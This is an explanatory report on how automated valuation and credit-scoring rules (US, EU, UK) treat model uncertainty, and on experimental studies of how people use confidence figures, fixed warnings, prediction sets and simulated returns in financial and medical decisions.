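Mortgage lenders also need to know what a home is worth. An automated valuation model estimates this from data such as recent nearby sales and the home's size and age. A federal rule on these models took effect on 1 October 2025. Six agencies wrote it to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

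The rule requires mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages into securities to adopt quality controls for the valuation models they use in covered decisions. The controls must be designed to "ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates", protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random sample testing and comply with anti-discrimination law. The agencies did not set a number for "high" and left each lender to decide what it means, depending on its size and the risks it takes.

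#### How the models report confidence

Many home valuation models give a measure of uncertainty with each estimate, usually a forecast standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error as a percentage of the home's value. If a model values a home at $400,000 with a forecast standard deviation of 10%, the sale price should fall between $360,000 and $440,000 about 68% of the time, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and the model doesn't tend to overestimate or underestimate.

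Suppose the owner wants to borrow $300,000 and the lender will lend at most 80% of the home's value. The home must then be worth at least $375,000. The same $400,000 estimate can be safe or doubtful:

| Forecast standard deviation | Chance that the price is within 10% of the estimate | Chance that the home is worth less than $375,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 11% |
| 10% | 68% | 27% |
| 13% | 56% | 32% |
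| 20% | 38% | 38% |

A lender could, for instance, accept estimates with a standard deviation below 10% and send an appraiser to the other homes. This is a good use of a case-level statement because it sends human effort to the cases where the model is least reliable.

Vendors often convert the standard deviation into a score or a label, which loses information. Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from US lenders, has classed estimates from its own model as high-confidence when the standard deviation is 13% or less. As the table shows, an estimate at that limit would miss the sale price by more than 10% nearly half the time. Vendors that report scores out of 100 each use their own scale, so an 85 from one may mean something different from an 85 from another.

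One commenter on the draft rule asked for standard confidence scores and reporting formats. The agencies refused because they thought uniform requirements could interfere with appropriate uses of the models and would become unmanageable as technology changed, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). This is a fair argument against telling developers how to build a model, but a weaker one against a common way to report error. For example, the share of similar homes that sold within 10% of the estimate would mean the same thing whatever technology produced the estimate.

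Even a common measure would need careful testing. Vendors test their models against sale prices, and some models use the asking price when a home is on the market. Asking prices tend to be close to sale prices, so these models can do very well in the tests. But an owner who wants to refinance hasn't listed her home, so the model has to value it without an asking price. One commenter asked the agencies for guidance on whether models should use pricing information, but the rule leaves the question to lenders.

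#### What the borrower sees

Another commenter proposed a definition of these models, written for consumers, that would disclose how uncertain their estimates are. The agencies rejected it because it departed too far from the wording of the law.

Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants a copy of any written valuation for a first mortgage on a home, and under the CFPB's commentary this includes reports from automated models. If the vendor's report includes a standard deviation of 13% or a confidence score of 85, the borrower gets that too, but the lender doesn't have to explain it. On a $400,000 valuation, a standard deviation of 13% means a margin of about $52,000 either way, and the true price would fall outside that range about a third of the time. A borrower who knew this could reasonably ask for an appraisal.

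### Explanation rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Credit agencies can therefore owe people an explanation even when the lender makes the final decision.

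On 27 February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people must be told about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

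The court suggested that one way to explain a result may be to show how far different data would have changed it. A lender could tell the applicant with 197 points that she would have passed if her debt payments had taken 34% of her income instead of 38%. Unlike a US notice, this would show her that she had narrowly missed, but it would not show her that a three-point difference is well within the model's margin of error.

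#### The new Consumer Credit Directive

EU member states must apply the new Consumer Credit Directive through national laws from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, she can ask for human intervention. This entitles her to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the "logic and risks" of the automated processing, and a chance to give her own view and have the lender review its decision. If the lender refuses her application after an automated assessment, it must tell her that the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

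The word "risks" is the best legal basis so far for telling borrowers about uncertainty. A lender could meet this duty by telling a borrower that its model sometimes misjudges people with short credit histories, and that hers is short. It could also send everyone a fixed, general warning about the risk of error. The directive doesn't specify which is enough, so national authorities and courts will have to decide.

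Human review also depends on what the reviewer is told. A reviewer who sees only the total of 197 and the cut-off of 200 has little reason to change the result. If she also sees the interval from 188 to 206, she knows that the score doesn't settle the case and that a payslip or a letter from an employer might.

#### The AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must:

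- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use
- describe known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups
- design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it

These instructions go to the lender. The lender must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Anyone significantly harmed by its decision can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. None of these rules requires the lender to pass on the accuracy figures.

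The Act doesn't specify which accuracy metric to use. A developer might report the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks people. A model that estimated everyone's chance of default at twice its real value would have the same AUROC as an accurate one, because the ranking would be the same, but a bank using it with a 5% limit would refuse everyone whose real risk was above 2.5%. An accuracy statement that omitted calibration, which is how closely estimated risks match real ones, could seem to satisfy the Act on a careless reading while hiding the error most relevant to applicants.

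There is also some doubt about which credit models the Act covers. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, which exclude some traditional uses of logistic regression. Many lenders still use scorecards built that way, so the Act may cover a bank's newer models but not its older scorecards.

#### Medical devices and the start dates

The same duties cover many medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions. The developer of such software would have to give hospitals accuracy metrics as well as the "limits of accuracy" that device law already requires. The right to an explanation generally doesn't cover these devices, because it applies to a separate list of uses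 that includes credit scoring and emergency triage.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and a year later for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's rules on chatbots and general-purpose models follow a separate timetable.

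In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed going beyond a delay for medical devices, by taking them out of the direct scope of the high-risk duties and leaving the matter to device law. If the proposal passes, clinicians might never receive the accuracy statement that the AI Act was meant to give them.

### The United Kingdom

UK consumer credit law has no equivalent of Regulation B's list of reasons. A lender that refuses an applicant because of information from a credit reference agency must tell the applicant this and name the agency, so that she can check her file. Data protection law also gives people a right to information about significant decisions that are fully automated, and to human review of them. The Financial Conduct Authority has run an experiment on whether explaining credit decisions helps people find mistakes in them.

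## When a confidence figure can improve a decision

Disclosure rules assume that people who know how uncertain an estimate is will make better decisions. A confidence figure can have that effect under four conditions:

1. The figure is calibrated, so that it matches how often the tool is right.
2. It has resolution, so that it separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. The user notices the figure and understands it.
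4. The user has a better option when the figure is low, such as her own judgement, a second opinion or another test.

### Following only the confident answers

Tool B, from the earlier comparison of confidence figures, is right on 57 of the 60 answers it gives with 95% confidence and on 23 of the 40 it gives with 57.5% confidence. Suppose its user would be right 70% of the time on her own, on every kind of case. If she follows the tool's 60 confident answers and uses her own judgement on the other 40, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 right. She would get 70 right using only her own judgement and 80 by always following the tool.

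Now suppose she struggles with the same cases as the tool. She is right 80% of the time on the 60 cases where the tool is confident and 55% of the time on the other 40, which still averages 70%. The same policy now gives 57 + 22 = 79 correct decisions, one fewer than always following the tool. The confidence figure is as good as before, but she does slightly worse than the tool on the doubtful cases.

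She could also send the 40 doubtful cases to a specialist instead of judging them herself. If the specialist is right 90% of the time, the total rises to 93 right answers. Sending 40 random cases to the same specialist gives 84, so using the confidence figure to choose the cases adds nine right answers with the same number of referrals. A mortgage lender uses a confidence figure this way when it orders appraisals only for the homes whose automated valuations have the lowest confidence.

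A fixed warning is the same for every case, so she can't use it to sort them. If it makes her more cautious overall, so that she uses her own judgement on 40 cases picked at random, she gets 76 right, four fewer than if she had ignored the warning. A fixed warning would help only someone who trusted the tool too much in general.

Calibration matters because she has to compare the tool's figure with her own chance of being right. If tool B reported 98% and 75% for the same two groups of answers, both figures would exceed her 70%, so she would always follow it and get 80 right. If it reported 65% and 45%, she would never follow it and get 70 right. She could learn what the figures mean with enough feedback, but most people plan for retirement only once, so they have little chance to learn this way.

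A calibrated probability can improve a decision without making the diagnosis more accurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who sees a skin condition that could be psoriasis or melanoma. Suppose a tool puts the chance of melanoma at 15%, and missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The doctor should refer any patient whose chance of melanoma is above about 5%, so she should refer this one even though psoriasis is more likely. She doesn't need to be a better diagnostician than the tool to do this. Most laboratory studies score only the share of right answers, so they would not measure this benefit.

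### Measuring appropriate reliance

Final accuracy does not show how well someone used a tool, because a user who copied every answer from tool B would score 80. Researchers therefore often ask participants to answer before seeing the advice, and then look at the cases where their answer and the advice differ.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes two measures from 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often users adopt the tool's advice when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when they were right at first and the tool was wrong.

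Take a user who is right 70% of the time and a tool that is right 80% of the time, on yes-or-no questions, with unrelated errors. In 100 cases, both are right in 56, only the tool in 24, only the user in 14 and neither in 6. If she never changes an answer that the tool agrees with, the number she gets right is

56 + 24 × relative AI reliance + 14 × relative self-reliance

| What she does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right out of 100 |
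|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Follows it on 60 random cases | 60% | 40% | 76 |
| Follows tool B's 60 confident answers | 71% | 85% | 85 |

A disclosure that only makes people more cautious raises self-reliance and lowers AI reliance. Here that does more harm than good, because the tool alone is right in 24 cases and she alone is right in 14.

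Raees and Papangelis report that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite one study for this, and 20 of their 22 studies used people without expertise in the task, so the finding is weak evidence about doctors or loan officers.

### Overconfident and underconfident tools

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a tool misstates its confidence. They asked 126 people to pick which of three places a city photo came from. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

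| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now described the AI correctly. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly. On this evidence, a regulator would do better to require a firm to correct an inflated figure than to let it add a warning.

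Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022, however, that presenting an AI as more confident than it was could improve people's final decisions. This is plausible when the tool is much better than its users and they follow it too rarely, as in the table above, where following the tool in all 100 cases instead of a random 60 raises the score from 76 to 80. But users who can't detect overconfidence would follow a bad tool just as readily.

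### How people read a percentage

A calibrated figure may still have little influence on what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's estimate of the chance of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another experiment, participants saw a borrower's predicted chance of repaying and decided whether to approve the loan. Recalibrating the rain model cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but calibration was not enough to make people's decisions closely follow the predictions in either experiment.

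The researchers' explanation comes from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risks. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ measures the distortion. With γ at 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. To make an 80% chance feel like 80%, a tool would have to display about 91%. When Nizri and colleagues adjusted the calibrated figures in this way, decisions followed the predictions more closely in both experiments, though participants did not report more trust in the model.

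This result is difficult for disclosure rules because the adjusted figure is no longer calibrated. It would mislead anyone who takes percentages at face value, and a firm that displayed 91% for an 80% chance could hardly defend it to a regulator. The experiments also measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether people decided well.

People may also pay little attention to what a percentage measures. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), users made better decisions when they saw scores for the quality of an AI's explanations of its answers about images. Relabelling the same scores as "AI confidence" hardly changed the results. If this holds elsewhere, a customer could easily misread a retirement planner's 72% chance of success as 72% confidence in its calculation.

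People sometimes resist a judgment more when it is stated with higher confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written statements with a fictitious lie detector's verdicts. Participants followed a detector with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they moved away from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Their input either worsened the detector's results or made no difference. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and dislike accusing others. The scale may also explain part of the effect, because a verdict near one end leaves little room to move except towards the middle.

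Where uncertainty is marked also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, compared marking uncertainty on single words, on relations between statements and on the whole answer. It reports that word-level marks made people agree with the model more without helping them find its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

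### Doubt attached to the wrong answers

A tool with poor resolution marks many right answers as uncertain and too few wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley measured this effect with 210 people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI placed one. They usually could not see the piece, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen correctly.

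With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to each message, and a phrase expressing uncertainty to messages about placements that the researchers knew were wrong. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

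No real product could place its hedges that well, because that would require knowing which answers were wrong. The researchers also tried placing them according to the model's own uncertainty. That signal had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance, and the resulting hedges could do more harm than good. A rule requiring a tool to express doubt could have the same result if no one checked how well that doubt separated wrong answers from right ones.

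### When the user knows no better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an early test of displayed confidence that closely resembles the example in which the user got 79. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), they asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

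Participants who saw the figure switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, so their trust moved in the right direction. But their final accuracy did not improve. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants, who were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. The experiment had only nine people in each version, so it could have missed a small gain.

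In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles. People working alone solved 25%. With suggestions from an AI that was right 60% of the time, people solved 54% to 61%, depending on what else they saw. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but the differences between the assisted groups were small enough to be due to chance.

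Still, participants did not fully use the information in the probabilities. After the experiment, the researchers applied a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have solved 69.5% of the problems. A firm could sometimes benefit more from using a confidence figure to decide which cases go to a person than from showing the figure to that person.

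Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test. Probabilities again did not help. Participants got 47% right with them, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. Written explanations by a language model raised the score to 72.5%, the only result above the AI's own 60%. Readers can check an argument for mistakes, so they can do better than the tool. Even so, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers, and the explanations did not help on the visual puzzles.

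#### People who have something to add

Experts with knowledge that the tool lacks can gain from working with it. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths. On the collaborative questions, players first agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations. The combined teams did better than either the people or the AI alone.

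The confidence scores helped the players little. When the players and an AI disagreed, using its confidence to decide who was right worked about as well as chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and helped players abandon wrong answers. But when one of the two AIs supported the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

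Even a calibrated figure can be hard to combine with one's own knowledge. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows theoretically that a rational user may be unlikely to find the best decision policy unless the tool's confidence is aligned with hers. Alignment means that an outcome is at least as likely in cases where both are more confident in it.

For example, suppose a tool gives a group of loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying. Half of them impress the loan officer with their steady jobs, which the tool already weights too heavily, and 65% of these repay. Of the other half, 75% repay. The tool's 70% is calibrated for the whole group, but the officer would do best to favour the applicants she trusts less, and she is unlikely to discover this.

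*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested how alignment between an AI's confidence and people's own confidence affects decisions, using a card game with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a randomly drawn card, and could change their guess after seeing the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants tended to see. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups made the best final guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Adjusting the AI's figures to fit participants' own confidence also helped, but only by about 2 points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical result that perfect alignment lets people learn the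 best policy faster.

#### Users' confidence in themselves

To decide when to overrule a tool, a user needs to know how often she is right, and the tool's confidence figure can distort her sense of this. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people completed three rounds of 40 income guesses like those in the 2020 experiment, working with an AI only in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of about 80%, while participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

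In the second round, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's 80%, and it stayed closer to that level in the third round, without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first round, but not in the later rounds. Most participants were already overconfident and became more so. Immediate feedback on each answer reduced the shift towards 80%.

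Participants whose confidence was further from their real accuracy also tended to make worse final decisions with the AI as adviser. This is only a correlation, but misjudging one's own accuracy would be expected to lead to worse decisions. For example, a user who is right on 55% of tool B's doubtful cases, but has come to believe she is right on 80%, will overrule the tool when she should not.

### Prediction sets

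Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, which is longer when the model's uncertainty is higher. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists in a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Participants identified objects in photos taken from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal list.

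People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks, even though the two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. For the photos, the rates were 94% for the conformal lists, which had 1.7 items on average, and 95% for the fixed ones. Conformal lists probably helped more because a short list both signals confidence and leaves fewer options to consider. Unlike most users of financial or medical tools, participants had 20 practice examples and saw the right answer after each question.

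The trial had no group that saw only the model's single best answer, which was right for 83% of the photos. Zhang and Kamali (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On easy images, people with conformal lists did no better than people with a single answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. On images unlike those the model had learned from, conformal lists had some advantage, especially when they were short.

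Hullman and colleagues point out that a list doesn't show the user how to choose among its items. In the earlier hospital example, the clinician saw only pneumonia and bronchitis, and could not tell that the model gave pneumonia more than twice the probability of bronchitis. The list also left out the 5% chance of a lung clot, which might have been the best reason to order a scan. A missed clot and a missed case of bronchitis count equally toward the coverage guarantee, so a hospital that cares more about one than the other would need to show the probabilities or set a lower threshold for dangerous conditions.

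## What warnings, ranges and explanations do to investors and borrowers

Investors and borrowers mostly see a fixed warning, a table of possible returns or a list of reasons for a refusal, and rarely see confidence figures like those in the laboratory studies. Researchers have studied fixed warnings the longest, with mostly discouraging results.

### Warnings about past returns

US fund advertisements that show past returns must warn readers that those returns don't guarantee future ones. In *Worthless Warnings*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested whether the warning affects investors. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*, their participants were more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities. They read an advertisement, closely resembling a real one from *Money* magazine, for an invented fund that had beaten its peers. They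 then estimated the fund's future returns and said how likely they were to invest. Those who saw the required warning expected returns just as high as those who saw no warning, and were just as willing to invest.

The warning's wording may be part of the problem. People already know that investments carry no guarantee, so they may take the warning to mean that strong past returns are a good sign, though not a promise.

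The researchers also tested a stronger warning, which stated that investors should not expect the fund's performance to continue, that funds that beat their peers generally don't keep doing so, and that "Strong past performance is often a matter of chance". *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) reports that this warning reduced expectations and willingness to invest by 12–23%, depending on the measure. On some measures, readers disregarded the past returns completely. The researchers conceded that students in an experiment probably read advertisements more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine, so the stronger warning would probably have less effect in practice.

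Later work supports the finding on the required warning. In seven experiments reported in *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) found that people understood the required disclosure but misapplied it because they believed a fund's winning streak would continue. A regulator that checked only whether people understood the disclosure would therefore have approved it. Stronger wording had some success.

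A warning can also lower people's opinion of a document without changing the estimates they base on it. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment in which nonprofessional investors valued a beverage company after reading a press release. Half of the releases carried a 120-word caution against relying too much on forward-looking projections. Readers of the caution rated the release less reliable than other readers did (4.86 versus 5.36 on a seven-point scale), but their valuations fell by about as much.

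These experiments didn't test the fixed warning on US retirement planners, which describes the projections as hypothetical and not guaranteed. It probably has little effect, since it closely resembles the fund warning. But a stronger version might do harm. Investors would be better off ignoring a fund's past returns, but a planner's 72% figure contains some information, and a customer who ignored it completely would have to guess how much to save.

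### A warning that names something better

*Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) tested the standard warning under more realistic conditions. In three preregistered experiments, 1,600 Americans each chose between a low-fee fund and a high-fee one 60 times, seeing both funds' returns after every choice. Each choice represented one month, and participants earned a bonus based on the returns of the funds they picked. Both funds followed the S&P 500 with random variation, so fees were the only lasting difference between them.

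Some participants saw no warning, and some saw "Past performance does not guarantee future results". In two of the experiments, a third group read that some people rely on past performance, but "funds with low fees have the highest future results".

| Participants and funds | No warning | Standard warning | Warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had owned shares; index funds | 86% | 84% | Not tested |
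| Had owned shares; actively managed funds | 79% | 78% | 91% |
| Had never owned shares; index funds | 66% | 66% | 89% |

The table shows how often participants chose the cheaper fund. The standard warning made no significant difference overall, and people with low financial literacy tended to choose worse with it. The warning about fees most helped people who had never owned shares, who also made the worst choices without it.

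Over the 60 rounds, practice raised the share of choices that went to the cheaper fund by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Learning was hard because the index funds' annual fees, 0.1% and 0.7%, differed by only 0.05 percentage points a month, while each fund's return varied randomly by about 2 points. The cheaper fund therefore did better in just under 51 months out of 100, and even after all 60 months it was ahead only about 55% of the time. Real investors face the same problem, so they can't be expected to learn from their own returns that a warning is right.

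The warning about fees is less effective when funds with higher fees have better past returns. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker tested the same warning on 1,003 Americans, who each made one choice among four funds. The fund with the highest fee (2% a year) had the best past return (8%), and the fund with the lowest fee (0.5%) had the worst (2%). Of the participants who read the standard warning, 12.3% chose the lowest-fee fund, compared with 20.7% of those who read the fee warning. A different sentence, which described fees as a permanent loss of wealth, made no significant difference.

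Four in five people still paid more than they had to. But the sentence about fees worked best among the short warnings in these experiments, probably because it tells readers what to look at instead of past returns. This is the fourth condition for a useful confidence figure, that the user must have a better option when the figure is low.

Another remedy is to print the typical result next to the impressive one. Taha describes an experiment for the US Federal Trade Commission with advertisements in which customers of a weight-loss programme said they had lost 24 to 36 pounds. Without a disclosure, 67% of participants thought that new users could expect to lose at least 20 pounds on average. A system-level disclosure that the average user lost about 10 pounds in three months reduced this share a good deal, but 46% still expected an average loss at least twice the stated one.

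Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, argue that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning and should seriously consider banning advertisements of past returns, as it once did. Taha told reporters that if a good disclosure makes people disregard the data, there is little point in allowing the data. This is a strong argument against advertising a single fund's best years, but it doesn't extend easily to planners and risk scores, whose estimates people should discount but still use.

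### Ranges and probabilities in the EU's key information document

Before revising its key information document for investment products, the EU tested the document's presentation on 7,684 people responsible for their household's finances in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden (European Commission, *Consumer testing services*, 2020). Participants saw documents for two products, chose one, and answered questions about the products' features.

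Some participants saw the existing document, with its stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. Others saw a version that replaced the stress scenario with the minimum return and added odds, such as "a 9 in 10 chance of doing worse" than a given scenario. Further versions also added ten years of past performance or, for complex products, worked examples.

People chose about equally well with every version. When both products were funds, 72% to 75% picked the better one. But understanding improved, from a very low level. The researchers asked participants to imagine making the same investment 100 times and say how many times the result would fall below the unfavourable scenario or rise above the favourable one.

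| Product and question | Right with the existing document | Right with the odds added |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, below the unfavourable scenario | 12% | 28% |
| Fund, above the favourable scenario | 14% | 23% |
| Insurance product, below the unfavourable scenario | 11% | 27% |
| Insurance product, above the favourable scenario | 11% | 22% |
| Structured product, below the unfavourable scenario | 11% | 19% |
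| Structured product, above the favourable scenario | 9% | 13% |

The existing document didn't give the probabilities, so participants who saw it and answered correctly were guessing or inferring. The questions about the favourable scenario test understanding better, because readers had to work out that a 9 in 10 chance of doing worse means a 1 in 10 chance of doing better. After subtracting lucky guesses, the European Commission's final report estimates that about 10% of participants understood the probabilities.

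Low numeracy probably explains much of this. Taha cites a study in which three highly educated groups answered three questions, such as how many of 1,000 people would win a prize if each had a 1% chance. Between 15% and 21% of each group got all three right.

As with the warnings, many people who saw a fund's past performance accepted a general principle but did not apply it to that fund. About two-thirds of those shown its last ten years agreed that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of future returns, because the future may differ from the past. But only 32% answered correctly when asked whether the fund's number of good years meant an above-average chance of making money. The UK's new product summaries show past performance but no forecast, so they depend on readers both accepting this principle and applying it to the product.

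Adding information to the documents may have improved some choices. Among participants who strongly disliked losses and were choosing between a fund and an insurance product, 55% of those shown the existing document picked the product more likely to lose money, compared with 29% to 39% of those shown versions that added past performance and the odds. But this was one of many comparisons, and the researchers found no general trend. The most complicated insurance document, with three sets of past figures, reduced the share of people who chose the better product by 4.5 percentage points compared with the version that added only the odds.

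The EU's financial supervisors concluded that they might not need to change the presentation much, as long as the figures were appropriate. The figures mattered more than the layout, because the old formula's inflated returns would have misled even a reader who understood the document perfectly.

### Letting people sample simulated returns

People who struggle with stated probabilities might do better by watching outcomes. A tool can draw possible returns one at a time and add each to a chart, so that the user sees how often losses occur. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) tested such a "risk tool" with people who divided money between a risky fund and a safe one. Users of the tool put more into the risky fund. They also saw it as less risky and recalled its expected return and chance of a loss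 more accurately. They were no more dissatisfied with their returns afterwards.

CFA Institute's *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (2015) summarises a similar experiment. Participants read a description of products with and without protection from losses, sometimes with a graph, and chose among them. They then sampled returns and chose again. According to a later account, sampling helped investors understand the risk accurately and led them to invest more in shares.

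A much larger test failed to reproduce these encouraging results. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions*, ran four online studies with 3,804 people in the UK. Participants divided a portfolio of about £100 between shares and a deposit over 20 periods, and received a small bonus based on the result. Before investing, some used the risk tool, some sampled single outcomes as numbers, some saw a curve of possible returns, and some read a description with ranges. A control group had no help.

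In the first study, shares had the higher expected return. Participants put 53% of their money into shares after using the risk tool, 51% after the description and 52% with no help. The researchers found no effect on how risky participants thought the shares were. They also found no benefit from the tools in how confident or informed participants felt, or among those given 20 periods of practice first.

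The second study shows more about the quality of decisions. In each period, the shares had a 2% chance of a crash that would wipe out about 70% of their value. This cut their expected return per period from 2.16% to 0.72%, below the deposit's 0.83%, so a participant who wanted the highest expected return and the least risk should have held only the deposit. Yet participants put 56% of their money into shares after using the risk tool and 53% with no help. Those who invested for 20 periods before reading the description held the least in shares, at 40%, though the researchers conclude that none of the tools made a general difference.

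Experience is a poor guide to rare events because most people never experience one. If a crash has a 2% chance of happening in each period, an investor has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 periods without one. Ranges can also leave out rare events. According to the description, participants who split their money equally would get a result between about £92 and £109 in 95 cases out of 100. A crash would cost them about £35, but it was unlikely enough to fall outside the range. A retirement planner that shows a 95% range can leave out the worst outcomes in the same way.

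The higher risk-taking in the 2013 experiment was not necessarily an improvement either. People who move money into shares because they understand them better may be deciding well, if shares really have the higher return. But the same tool with an optimistic assumption about returns would also push people toward shares, and they would have no way of noticing.

### Who gives the advice

Participants in these studies saw descriptions with ranges, much like those a robo-adviser might show a customer, but they received only facts about investments, not a recommendation. In 2024 the Ontario Securities Commission published an experiment in which Canadians divided a hypothetical sum among shares, bonds and cash after receiving a suggestion from a person, an AI tool or a person using an AI tool. They followed suggestions from the AI tool about as closely as those from the person.

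The Ontario experiment varied who gave the advice but not what the adviser disclosed about its uncertainty, so it can't show whether a note such as "we could not classify 15% of your holdings" would have made people more careful. It does suggest that investors don't automatically trust advice less when software produces it. A robo-adviser that discloses only that an algorithm manages the account therefore probably gives its customers little warning.

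### Explaining a credit refusal

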